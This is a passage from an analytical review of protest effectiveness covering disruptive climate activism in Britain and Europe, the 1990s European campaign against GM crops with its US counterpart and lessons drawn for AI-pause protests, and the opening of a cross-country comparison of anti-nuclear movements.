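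The study could not detect most slow effects. The researchers followed online attention for two weeks and opinion in the daily survey for up to six months. They could follow views for three years on only nine questions, covering four waves. This design would have missed Earth Day's apparent effect on children's later attitudes, as well as the career of a marcher who ran for a school board in 2023. Opinion may also change cumulatively across several waves. Brookings cites a 2017 Pew study in which a majority of white Americans already saw police shootings of Black people as signs of a broader problem, which suggests that some of the change in opinion on race came before 2020.

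Protesters in all fourteen waves made liberal demands, although about 14 percent of the protests in the consortium's data were conservative. The finding may not hold for movements like the Tea Party, which benefited the party out of power. Selecting waves by sudden jumps in activity leaves out campaigns that hold a small protest every week for years. The study also leaves out most strikes because Gethin and Pons put them in the miscellaneous category.

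Because so many crowd figures were missing, the main county comparison records only whether a county had any protest. Suppose 600 counties had one, and a large march raised support for the cause by 2 points in 100 of them, while a vigil of thirty people had no effect in the other 500. The average effect would be a third of a point, well within the range that Gethin and Pons cannot rule out. They also measured protesters as a share of the population and still found no meaningful effect on opinion, but that measure treats every protest without a crowd figure as if nobody had come.

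## Road blockades and attacks on artworks by climate activists

Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons suspect that protest has more effect when it breaks the usual rules. Climate activists in Europe have acted on a similar belief since 2018. Extinction Rebellion, which built part of its strategy on the 3.5 percent figure, blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week in April 2019. Just Stop Oil formed in 2022 to demand that Britain issue no new oil and gas licenses. Its members blocked oil depots and motorways, and two of them threw soup over the glass in front of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. In Germany, members of Last Generation glued themselves to busy roads. *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore* (Mannoni, 2026) counted 60 climate protests aimed at artworks worldwide between May 2022 and August 2024, more of them in Italy than in any other country.

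Activists disagreed about these tactics. In January 2023 Extinction Rebellion declared "We Quit" and stopped disrupting the general public, while Just Stop Oil continued (Scheuch, Ortiz and colleagues, 2024, *The power of protest in the media*).

Arguments about whether such protests backfire often confuse how people feel about the activists with their concern about the issue, their views on policy and what the government does. A commuter who is furious about a road blockade can still want fewer oil wells, and a government can change its policy regardless of what commuters think.

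### The activist's dilemma

The main experimental evidence against disruption comes from *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020). In six experiments, participants reacted to protests that were more or less extreme, meaning harmful to others or disruptive. In one, conservatives read about anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. In another, liberals read about protesters who stopped carloads of Donald Trump's supporters from reaching a campaign event. More extreme action reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. People who already agreed with the movement reacted much as others did. *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020) reports that the experiments had 3,399 participants and that extreme protests against Trump made people more willing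 to support him.

Feinberg and his co-authors think that people first judge an extreme action to be immoral, then feel less emotional connection with the activists, and so stop identifying with them. Activists face a dilemma because the same actions attract coverage and put pressure on institutions. They may not foresee this public reaction. In a pilot study that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, all but 7 of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they expected it to increase public support.

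In a later experiment by two of the same researchers, the loss was about half a standard deviation. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, described an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, poured animal blood on streets and in some cases advocated violence. Average support for the group was 3.94 with the marches and 2.99 with the extreme tactics. An extreme demand reduced support more, from 4.46 when the group wanted to improve conditions on farms to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals.

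James Ozden, who has studied Just Stop Oil, objects that these experiments remove the main advantage of disruption. Everyone in *Feinberg et al., 2020* reads about a protest, he points out, whereas outside the study far more people hear about a blockade than about a march. In an invented example, a march raises support for a policy by 2 points among the 1 percent of the public who read about it, and a blockade raises support by half a point among the 40 percent who read about that. Nationally, the march adds 0.02 points and the blockade 0.2. But if the blockade instead lowers support by half a point among its readers, it does ten times as much harm as the march does good. It therefore matters a great deal whether a blockade is less persuasive than a march or worse than no protest at all, and an experiment that compares it only with a march can't show which.

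### The radical flank effect

A blockade by one group may change how people see the rest of its movement. The radical flank effect occurs when a movement's more radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. A group that writes letters to members of parliament may look reasonable next to people who block motorways, or the public may associate the two and reject both. The term comes from Herbert Haines, who studied the funding of American civil rights organizations. According to Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest, he found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organizations as radical ones became prominent.

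Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate. In each, they described one group, varying its tactics and demands, and then a moderate group whose description never changed. In the radical version of the climate experiment, the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was about 0.14 standard deviations higher when the first group used radical tactics, in both experiments. The first group's demands made almost no difference. Radical tactics did not reduce support for climate policies.

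The moderate animal rights group gained a little over a quarter of what the radical one lost. That share may be lower under ordinary conditions, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge sharpens the contrast between them.

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopping traffic. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses surveys of the same people that the polling company YouGov conducted just before and just after the protests. Social Change Lab's report on the survey covers the 1,415 people who answered both times. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organization, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.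 Support grew most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had also grown.

Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil probably explains only about a third of the rise in average support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point went with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, compared with a total rise of 0.06. News of the UN climate summit COP27, which opened the day before the blockades began, may explain much of the rest. Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive groups, nevertheless presents the survey's full rise in support for Friends of the Earth's goals, from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, as evidence of a radical flank effect.

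The summit could also explain the link with awareness, if people who followed climate news that fortnight heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that such people should then have become more supportive of climate policies too, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with slightly less support for those policies, a difference small enough to be chance. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that the moderate group's gain brought no visible increase in support for the policies it wants.

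Two other experiments found no flank effect. In *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens asked 1,698 people in Germany to read one of three versions of a news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In the first, protesters stood in a park. In the second, they blocked the street. In the third, they blocked the street and a driver attacked them. Which version people read made little difference to how they felt about Fridays for Future, the movement behind the school strikes, and no difference to how likely they were to vote for each party.

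*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a larger experiment, with a representative sample of 8,001 French people. The experiment compared a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure with a control condition. None of the extreme tactics increased support for a moderate climate group. This sample is nearly three times as large as Simpson and colleagues' two samples combined, so the flank effect now looks much less dependable than it did in 2022.

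### Disliking the activists without changing sides

*Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, by Patterson and Mann, reports an October 2022 survey of 1,031 Americans about protests that shut down traffic or damaged art. Forty-six percent said such actions reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13 percent said they increased it. Even Democrats were somewhat more likely to report a decrease than an increase.

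People may be poor judges of what changes their minds, though. Shawn Patterson and Michael Mann also asked whether fossil fuels endanger public health, putting this question before the one on protests for half the sample and after it for the other half. Both halves gave similar answers. This is a limited test, since it reminded people of the protests with only one question and measured only one belief.

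Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which Jarren Nylund and colleagues had 178 Australian psychology students and 511 Britons read about either a rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building. Elisabetta Mannoni showed half of an Italian sample a real news report about activists who threw soup at the Mona Lisa in January 2024.

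The most realistic material comes from a British trial. Vandeweerdt and a co-author report its preliminary results in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. The researchers collected every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection. They compared 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who read none.

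The table sets out what each experiment compared with the disruptive protest, and the differences it found.

| Experiment | Sample | Compared with | View of the activists | Concern or salience | Support for policies or demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joly and colleagues | 1,698, Germany | Same protest in a park | Support for the action 8.0 in the park, 5.9 with a blockade (scale 1 to 11) | Not reported | No change |
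| Nylund, in Anthropocene Magazine | 511, Britain | Peaceful rally | Less support | More concern | No loss of support for the cause |
| Mannoni | 1,004, Italy | No article | Over four in five readers disapproved | No change | No change |
| Vandeweerdt | 3,222, Britain | No article | Share calling themselves environmentalists down from 54% to 49% | Share naming the environment a top problem up from 13% to 26%; worry unchanged | Up from 47% to 50% |
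| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001, France | Control condition | Less support | Not reported | Less support |

People disliked the disruptive activists in every experiment that asked about them, but the effect on policy views is much less clear. In a German experiment, blocking the street lowered ratings of the protesters by 2.1 points on an 11-point scale but did not reduce support for their demands. Philippe Joly and his co-authors conclude that blockades are unlikely to win over the undecided but don't drive supporters away. Their sample was self-selected, two thirds male and left-leaning, although the pattern was similar in most subgroups they checked. Many Germans also already had fixed ideas about these protests. Among participants who read about a protest in a park, 23 percent later remembered a blocked street.

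Only the last three experiments in the table bear on Ozden's question, because they compare a disruptive protest with none. Support for policy did not change in Italy, rose slightly in Britain and fell in France. The Italian study was too small to detect effects much below 10 points, so it could have missed a change as large as either of the others. The British gain of 3 points is fragile. With groups of 2,573 and 649 people, a simple comparison of two percentages has a margin of error of about 4 points, so detecting the gain must have depended on a finer scale or on statistical adjustments. The French loss is harder to attribute to chance, because it comes from the largest sample and grew as the tactics became more extreme. Even so, real articles may be a better guide than descriptions written for an experiment, because they also report what activists want and how the courts treat them.

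Mannoni also found that readers who endorsed the protest, or were unsure about it, were more worried about climate change and more willing to join a protest than the control group. This is weak evidence that the protest mobilized anyone, because people who accept throwing soup at a painting for the climate were probably more worried before reading about it, and the control group was not limited to such people.

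The clearest gain is in how important people consider the issue. Reading one article roughly doubled the share of Britons who named the environment among the country's top problems. In earlier experiments on a Danish motorway blockade and a disrupted snooker match, Clara Vandeweerdt found that readers were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue, according to the University of Copenhagen (2025). The gain may not last, since online attention after American protests disappeared within about three weeks.

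Surveys taken during real campaigns give weaker evidence that disruption raises concern about climate change. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) followed 832 people before, during and after Extinction Rebellion's London protests of April 2019. Their concern about the environment rose, but a BBC documentary by David Attenborough on climate change and Greta Thunberg's speech in Parliament, both in the same fortnight, may have contributed. When Just Stop Oil blocked oil depots in April 2022, Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each and found no significant change in concern about climate change or in support for the group's demands. By the last survey, 18 percent supported the protests and 56 percent opposed them. Searches for Just Stop Oil peaked at about 3 percent of Extinction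 Rebellion's earlier peak, partly because the war in Ukraine dominated the news.

Vandeweerdt and her collaborator think the gain in policy support probably matters more than the loss of environmentalist identity. Of the twelve colleagues they polled, six leaned towards the same view, one disagreed and five thought it was too uncertain to say. They argue that the protests made it slightly harder for the Conservative Party to abandon the plan to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035. They also report that British attitudes moved away from environmental positions over the two years they studied.

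### Disruption that looks constructive

A tactic's average effect on the public may hide its effect on the people a movement most needs to persuade. *Disrupting the System Constructively* (Shuman, Saguy and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies, with 3,650 participants, of conflicts between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Nonviolent action that breaks laws or social norms, such as an illegal sit-in, was more effective than ordinary protest, violence or no action at increasing willingness to grant concessions among members of the advantaged group who resisted change.

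Eric Shuman and his colleagues argue that resistant people respond to a protest according to how they read the protesters' motives. They can ignore a permitted march because it doesn't inconvenience them. They can't ignore a riot, but they see it as an attack and want to hit back. An illegal sit-in also puts pressure on them, and if they believe the protesters want a fair settlement, conceding becomes an acceptable way to end the trouble. The researchers call this constructive disruption. One experiment measured perceptions of both the pressure and the protesters' motives, and together these accounted statistically for the effect. Two further studies followed real protests, one of them over two months. *Evidence for the effectiveness of large scale disruptive protests* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Israel, where nonviolent disruption won the pro-democracy movement support from opponents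 while continuing to mobilize its own side.

Climate blockades fit this account badly. A driver stuck on the M25 can neither grant the demand nor end the blockade by making a concession. Joly and colleagues note that news pictures make such drivers look like hostages in a conflict between the activists and the government. If constructive disruption worked for Just Stop Oil, awareness of the group should have moved climate skeptics the most. Social Change Lab found a tendency in the opposite direction. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with less support for climate policies among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with more support among those who identified with it strongly. The pattern was not statistically significant when the researchers looked only at changes over the fortnight.

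Activists may be able to make their intentions easier to see. Commons Library's *Making a scene and making sense* uses the term "action logic" for the connection between an action and its goal, which is obvious when people block an oil depot but not when they throw soup at a painting. Feinberg and his co-authors suggest that activists explain why they are blocking a road, for instance with signs about the urgency of the cause. But choosing a more fitting target may not be enough. In Nylund's experiments, people judged a protest at a fossil fuel company's headquarters no more favorably than one at a shopping center.

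Who is protesting seems to matter as well as how. In early 2024 polls cited by Mannoni, 22 percent of Italians supported climate activists and 77 percent supported the farmers who were blocking roads at the same time. The climate campaign had gone on much longer, which may explain some of the difference. Last Generation has tried to escape its reputation by renaming itself New Generation, which Climate Matters' *Study of the month* presents as a way to turn attention back to the issue.

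### When activists damage property

Property damage probably reduces public support for activists more than a blockade does. The best evidence is the French experiment, which tested four protests ranging from a march to damaging infrastructure. Support fell further with each more extreme protest. Most other experiments combine damage with something else, so their results don't show the effect of damage alone. The activists in Nylund's experiment blockaded the building as well as painting it, and the radical climate group in Simpson and colleagues' study threw stones at people's cars.

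Activists who avoid damaging artworks may face as much public disapproval as those who damage them. Most protests targeting artworks used washable paint or struck protective glass, and left the work unharmed. In a second survey, of 1,025 people, Patterson and Mann asked half about activists "damaging pieces of art" and half about activists "pretending to damage" them, and both halves disapproved equally.

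Simpson and colleagues found a radical flank effect with property damage, while Joly and colleagues did not find one with a street blockade. Damage might produce a stronger effect than a blockade because it makes moderate groups look more reasonable by comparison. But the most extreme version of the French experiment included damage to infrastructure and still brought moderates no benefit, which counts against this explanation.

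A blockade mostly delays other road users, while wrecking a pipeline or pump costs its owner money, a form of pressure that public opinion surveys don't measure. Damaging property also brings heavier legal risk, since English law allows up to ten years in prison for criminal damage. The soup thrown at *Sunflowers* left the painting intact but damaged its frame, and in September 2024 a judge sentenced one of the two activists responsible to two years in prison and the other to twenty months.

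### New protest laws, prison terms and oil licenses

Britain's Parliament passed two laws against disruptive protest while these campaigns were under way. A 2022 act set a maximum of ten years in prison for causing a public nuisance, and a 2023 act made it an offense for protesters to lock themselves to objects or to interfere with major roads and other national infrastructure. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of both Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, to five years in prison for helping to plan the M25 blockade of November 2022, and four others to four years each. In March 2025 appeal judges reduced Hallam's term to four years.

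The new offenses closely match the activists' tactics, so a backlash among ministers is a plausible cause. But the government introduced the first of the two laws in March 2021, before Just Stop Oil existed, and that law also restricted noisy marches, which have nothing to do with blocking roads. Ministers who wanted wider powers over protest might have found another reason to take them. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026), which draws on media analysis and opinion surveys, calls the group's effect on state repression ambiguous.

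An Italian law of January 2024 set fines of 10,000 to 60,000 euros for defacing cultural heritage. By Mannoni's count, protests targeting artworks in Italy continued at a fairly steady rate in the following months.

It is also hard to show that the protests won better climate policy. On May 1, 2019, days after Extinction Rebellion left the streets of London, the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and in June Parliament set a target of net zero emissions by 2050. But ministers had asked their official advisers to study such a target in October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch, and the group had demanded net zero by 2025. *The impacts of climate activism*, from the House of Commons Library, links the Great British Insulation Scheme to Insulate Britain, a group that blocked motorways in 2021. Between those protests and the scheme, Russia invaded Ukraine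 and heating bills soared, which gave the government a strong reason to insulate homes regardless of the protests.

Just Stop Oil has the best case for having influenced policy. The Conservative government rejected its demand for an end to new oil and gas licenses and in July 2023 promised hundreds more in the North Sea. Labour promised to issue no licenses for new fields and won the election of July 2024. When Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, it said that its original demand had become government policy. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity* found that the protests had helped make new licenses a more salient issue and had compelled politicians to address them, without turning the public or policymakers against the net zero target. Protest seems to have affected the political agenda here, as it did in the studies of legislatures.

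It is harder to show that putting the issue on the agenda led to Labour's decision. In 2021, before Just Stop Oil existed, the International Energy Agency published a route to net zero that needed no new oil and gas fields, and other campaigners were already fighting the proposed Cambo field near Shetland. Either could have persuaded Labour without the blockades. The party also won the election mainly on other issues, after fourteen years of Conservative-led government. In November 2025 the government confirmed that it would issue no licenses for new fields, but it allowed some new production next to existing ones.

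## The European campaign against genetically modified crops

Just Stop Oil wanted a government to stop licensing new oil fields. More than twenty years earlier, European campaigners had won a similar halt to new genetically modified (GM) crops, which are plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by inserting one from another species. The European Union approved no new GM crop between April 1998 and May 2004. The campaigners were warning about a technical risk that few people could judge for themselves, and they faced some of the largest seed and chemical companies in the world.

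### From modified soy to a freeze on approvals

GM food caused little controversy in Europe at first. In 1996 British supermarkets began selling a clearly labeled purée of modified tomatoes, which The Conversation reports cost about 18 percent less by weight than ordinary purée. Later that year American farmers harvested soybeans that Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. According to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, written in late 1999, Monsanto and American trade associations told British food retailers that they would not separate these beans from ordinary ones. Because many processed foods contain soy, shoppers lost the choice that the labeled purée had given them.

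Governments acted before most shops did. In 1997 several countries banned approved GM crops under a safeguard clause in EU law, which allowed such bans on health or environmental grounds. The sociologist Gabriela Pechlaner (2023) writes that these bans triggered the freeze on new approvals. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) dates the last approval to April 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Germany's environment minister called the result a de facto moratorium, though he said ministers could not legally use the word "moratorium", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

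Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. By late April 1999 Tesco and the food manufacturer Unilever had followed, and all of Britain's major chains favored GM-free ingredients, as FWi's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999) reported. The EU had stopped approving GM crops a year earlier, so the wave of supermarket withdrawals can't have started the freeze. It probably made the freeze easier to keep, because ministers could see that few shops still wanted the products.

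The labeling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004. The next month the European Commission, the EU's executive, ended the moratorium by approving a modified sweet corn for import.

### Distrust after mad cow disease

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years insisting that the beef was safe. By late 1999 the human disease had killed 43 people in Britain. The same government also gave the official assurances about GM food.

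Opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Mad cow disease (BSE) can't explain all of this, because opposition grew most in Greece, which had not yet recorded a case, while Britain had by far the most infected cattle. Press coverage also became more frequent and more hostile in those years, and campaigners became more active, so the polls don't show how much each contributed.

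Some of the coverage rested on weak science. On a British television program in August 1998, the researcher Arpad Pusztai said that modified potatoes had slowed the growth of laboratory rats and damaged their immune systems. He soon lost his job, and other scientists called the work flawed and incomplete. The affair made GM food a tabloid story, and *The Nation* reports that *The Express* then campaigned against "Frankenfoods."

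### Supermarkets under pressure one at a time

In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman (2004) argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the industries that movements target, as distinct from governments, and that the structure of the food industry was a primary reason for the European movement's success. In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) tested this by comparing Britain, where campaigners effectively closed the market to GM food, with the United States, where a similar movement had negligible impact.

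The main difference between Britain and the United States was how concentrated grocery sales were. According to *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a student's summary of the article, the four largest food retailers made over 70 percent of grocery sales in Britain and 27 percent in the United States. Campaigners could therefore close most of the British market by persuading four companies, but the same success in the United States would have left almost three quarters of the market open.

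British chains also competed for the same shoppers. Iceland's technical manager flew to Brazil to find a supplier of unmodified soy, and the company then told customers that its rivals' food contained GM ingredients. The other chains then received letters and phone calls. The Independent reported that Tesco, the last of the big chains to give way, agreed in April 1999 to work with the environmental group Greenpeace on removing GM ingredients.

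Only about one in four customers in Tesco's survey wanted GM products off the shelves, and Marks & Spencer admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that rather few of its customers had asked for a ban. But supermarkets lost little by dropping GM food, because hardly anyone insisted on buying it and the shops could sell something else instead. Monsanto had no such substitute for its seeds, so campaigners did better by pressing the supermarkets than they would have done by pressing Monsanto.

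The damage then reached American soybean exporters. According to The Nation, American soy exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, although part of that drop came from a fall of roughly a third in soybean prices. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German pharmaceutical companies, found that an earlier movement against genetic engineering in Germany had made investment seem more uncertain and led some firms to shift money away from biotechnology projects at home.

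### How five governments blocked approvals

The structure of the grocery trade explains the removal of GM foods from shops better than it explains the moratorium. A few supermarket chains dominated the trade in Britain, but the British government opposed the moratorium. Italy and Greece signed the declaration supporting it, although they still had many small independent grocers.

EU voting rules mattered more here. In 1999 the fifteen member states had 87 votes, weighted roughly by population, and approving a crop took 62. The five countries that signed had 30 votes, so the other ten had only 57 even if they all agreed. A Commission spokesman told The Independent that there was not, and would not be, a large enough majority to approve new products. France and Italy both had environment ministers from Green parties at the time, so the campaign had allies in two of the governments with the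 most votes, which fits the political mediation model.

If ministers could not agree on a crop, the Commission could legally approve it itself, as it had done with a modified maize in January 1997. It held back after 1998, so the moratorium depended on the Commission's caution as well as on the five governments. The Commission was also cautious about challenging national bans. The EU's top scientific committee found no new evidence to support Austria's ban on two kinds of maize, but in December 1999 a senior official said that legal action was unlikely in the near future (Mann, 1999).

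The national bans outlasted the moratorium. In June 2005 the Commission proposed making five countries lift theirs, and ministers voted down all eight proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005). A 2015 law let countries ban GM crops from their fields for reasons other than risk, such as farm policy or land use. Within months, 17 of the 28 member states had used it to keep the crops off their whole territory.

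### Raids on field trials

Companies had to test GM crops outdoors, and activists in decontamination suits pulled up the plants. In France, the farmers' leader José Bové was one of 120 people who destroyed stores of modified maize. None of these actions needed a large crowd, and the campaign does not seem to have held a demonstration of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s.

The raids could attract news coverage and make research more expensive. About two thirds of the British raids were covert, which suggests that the aim was often to raise costs. Security added £180,000 to the cost of one later British wheat trial. The number of field trials in the EU fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, but the decline can't be credited to the raids alone, because companies also had good reason to stop testing crops that nobody would approve and supermarkets would not stock.

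The experiments on climate protest suggest that property damage reduces public support for activists. Nobody ran similar experiments on the GM raids, but there are signs that the public was lenient. In September 2000 a jury in Norwich acquitted the head of Greenpeace in Britain and 27 others of criminal damage to a field of modified maize. The connection between the action and the demand was also much clearer than when climate activists threw soup at a painting, because the GM activists were destroying the plants they wanted banned.

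### The same campaign in the United States

American activists used many of the same tactics with far less success. Pechlaner reports that by 2017, GM varieties made up 93 percent of US maize and 94 percent of US soybeans. After making little progress at the federal level, campaigners sought mandatory labels from the states. Around 90 percent of Americans supported labeling in polls, but voters rejected it in all four major ballot measures between 2012 and 2014.

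| State | Year | Vote for labeling |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2012 | 48.6% |
| Washington | 2013 | 48.9% |
| Colorado | 2014 | 34.5% |
| Oregon | 2014 | 49.9% |

Opponents, mostly food and seed companies, spent $101 million on these four campaigns, while supporters of labeling spent $26 million. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014, and Congress overrode it within weeks of its taking effect in 2016. The federal standard that replaced it let companies provide a phone number or scannable code instead of printing the information on the package. American states had no equivalent of the allies in the Council that European governments could count on to protect their crop bans.

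Schurman and Munro's explanation is persuasive, but comparing two countries can't isolate one cause because they differ in too many ways. Americans had not lived through a scandal like BSE, and they trusted their food regulators more. American supermarkets were also more inclined to side with food manufacturers against the activists.

The American campaign succeeded where buyers were few or foreign. Messer, reviewing Schurman and Munro's 2010 book *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describes how Monsanto abandoned genetically modified potatoes and wheat because processors, restaurants and farmers feared losing customers at home and abroad. A few processors and fast-food chains buy a large share of American potatoes, and about half the wheat crop was exported. Both cases fit the theory, and the wheat case also means that European shoppers had some influence over what farmers planted in North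 Dakota.

### The campaign as a model for AI protest

In 2023 a researcher who had joined several AI protests studied the European campaign to judge whether protests could bring about a pause in AI development in the United States within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours researching the history and surveyed six historians. He chose this case because GM crops, like AI, were a new and profitable technology backed by powerful companies, and because the campaign succeeded without a disaster on the scale of a nuclear meltdown.

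He found some grounds for hope. The public was already worried about AI, and small protests had received wide coverage. He also thought AI companies were not yet lobbying harder than the biotechnology industry had, though he warned this could change quickly.

But he doubted that protesters could win a pause soon, mainly because they had no party in government on their side. A consumer campaign would also have less force than it had against GM crops, because AI companies were losing money on their products in the hope of much larger gains later, many people used the products free, and AI had too many uses for a boycott to cover. GM crops had little military or diplomatic importance, whereas politicians who took AI's dangers seriously might want to hurry for fear that China would get ahead. A few American states could not set off the kind of escalation that European governments did, since a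 company could move its work to another state. He thought sabotage of chip production would drive away supporters and bring a harsh government response without changing what companies did.

His study uses Europe, where the campaign won, as a precedent for a decision in Washington. The American campaign, which opposed the same technology with many of the same arguments, is a closer precedent, and it mostly lost. His narrower view that pressure on companies might win particular safety measures, even if it could not stop development, holds up better. The supermarkets likewise changed what they sold without accepting the activists' case.

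### Winning without being right

Tesco removed GM ingredients while saying it believed they were perfectly safe, according to a 1999 news report republished by IATP, an American farm policy institute. Later research supported Tesco's belief. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of studies it had funded and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reached a similar conclusion about eating them. A May 1999 laboratory study had suggested that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch butterflies, but field research two years later found the risk negligible.

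Some of the campaigners' concerns had merit. In June 1999 the Commission's own scientists called for an end to antibiotic "marker" genes in GM products because these might make some medicines less effective, as European Sources Online reported. Weeds that survive Roundup have since become a serious problem for American farmers, mainly because farmers sprayed so much of it on modified crops. Many activists cared most about labels or a few companies' control of the seed supply, which no feeding trial could settle. Several of the American campaigners Pechlaner interviewed did not oppose GM crops as such but wanted them better regulated.

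Even so, the claim that GM food was dangerous to eat helped win the campaign, although the evidence did not support it. The researcher who studied the campaign for lessons about AI protest agreed that Europe had over-regulated the crops. The same claims about the same crops prevailed in Britain and failed in the United States, so their truth cannot explain the difference. Whether a movement wins or loses is therefore poor evidence of whether its claims about risk are true.

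Lohmann's signaling model helps explain why politicians could learn so little from this protest. In that model, a protest is informative because some of the protesters have seen signs of harm for themselves. British shoppers had no private evidence about the safety of modified soy. A minister could learn from their letters how much people distrusted the food industry, which is worth knowing, but not whether the food was harmful.

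### What remained by 2026

The campaign's gains lasted longest where labels made GM ingredients visible to shoppers. Products containing GM ingredients needed a label after 2004, and companies left the ingredients out to avoid it. A survey of leading food companies, published by the campaigning news service GMWatch (2005), found that 49 of 60 kept GM ingredients out of their own brands, at least in their main European market. Meat from animals that ate GM feed needed no label, however. British supermarkets banned such feed from their own-brand supply chains around 2001 but had dropped the bans by 2013. In a later poll cited by The Ecologist, only 21 percent of British adults knew that no supermarket still had a ban.

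Gene editing, a newer method of altering plants, reopened the argument. It can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without leaving a gene from another species in it. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old GM rules covered such plants. The European Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on June 17, 2026. They apply from July 2028.

The new law creates two categories. A plant with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as an ordinary plant once officials have verified that it qualifies. Plants with larger changes stay under the strict rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that the European Parliament insisted that the lighter category exclude plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide. Those were the two main kinds of crop that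 campaigners fought in the 1990s. Countries may still ban the more heavily altered plants from their fields, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. The law does not ease approval for farm animals or microorganisms, an omission that Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) regret in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

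The restrictions on the original GM crops have held for more than a quarter of a century, but they did not extend automatically to gene editing, the technology that came next. *Review 606*, from the campaign group GMWatch in October 2026, concedes that the industry has won deregulation of new gene-edited crops but notes that it has not undone the older rules. Opponents of deregulation have begun lawsuits in the EU, and in June 2026 the High Court in London ruled that the British government had acted unlawfully when it dropped mandatory labeling and tracing for gene-edited organisms.

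## Protest against nuclear power in four countries

Campaigners kept GM food out of British shops largely by pressing a few supermarket chains. Opponents of nuclear power had to work through politicians, officials and courts instead, because households could not choose which power station supplied their electricity. From the early 1970s they fought planned reactors in most Western democracies, with much the same fears about accidents and waste. Some governments built nearly all the reactors they had planned, while others abandoned their plans. Researchers can therefore compare similar campaigns in different political systems.

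### Kitschelt's two dimensions

The best-known comparison is the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which covers France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. A political opportunity structure is the set of lasting features of a political system that help or hinder a movement. Kitschelt looked at institutions that change little from one election to the next, whereas studies of political mediation pay close attention to who holds office.

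He placed each country on two dimensions, which Honda (1997) sets out in detail in *Political Process Approach*. The first is how open the system is to new demands. It is more open if many parties and groups voice demands, the legislature is independent of the executive, interest groups compete freely for influence, and new demands can easily win a majority. The second is how able the government is to carry out its decisions. It is more able if the administration is centralized, the government has strong control over the economy, and the courts depend on the executive.

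Kitschelt expected activists to use channels such as elections and hearings in open systems and to turn to confrontation in closed ones. Where the government had trouble carrying out its decisions, opponents could still obstruct a program they had failed to prevent.

The table adds two measures of results. The delays are Kitschelt's averages for plants due to open between 1976 and 1980. The last column, from Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, is the number of reactors that each country had planned but never built, or had abandoned, before the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

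| Country | Open to demands | Able to carry out decisions | Typical tactics | Average delay by 1984 | Planned reactors given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Party politics, a referendum | 26 months | 8% |
| United States | Yes | No | Licensing hearings, lawsuits, state ballot measures, lobbying | 86 months | 40% |
| West Germany | No | No | Site occupations, large demonstrations, lawsuits | 56 months | 34% |
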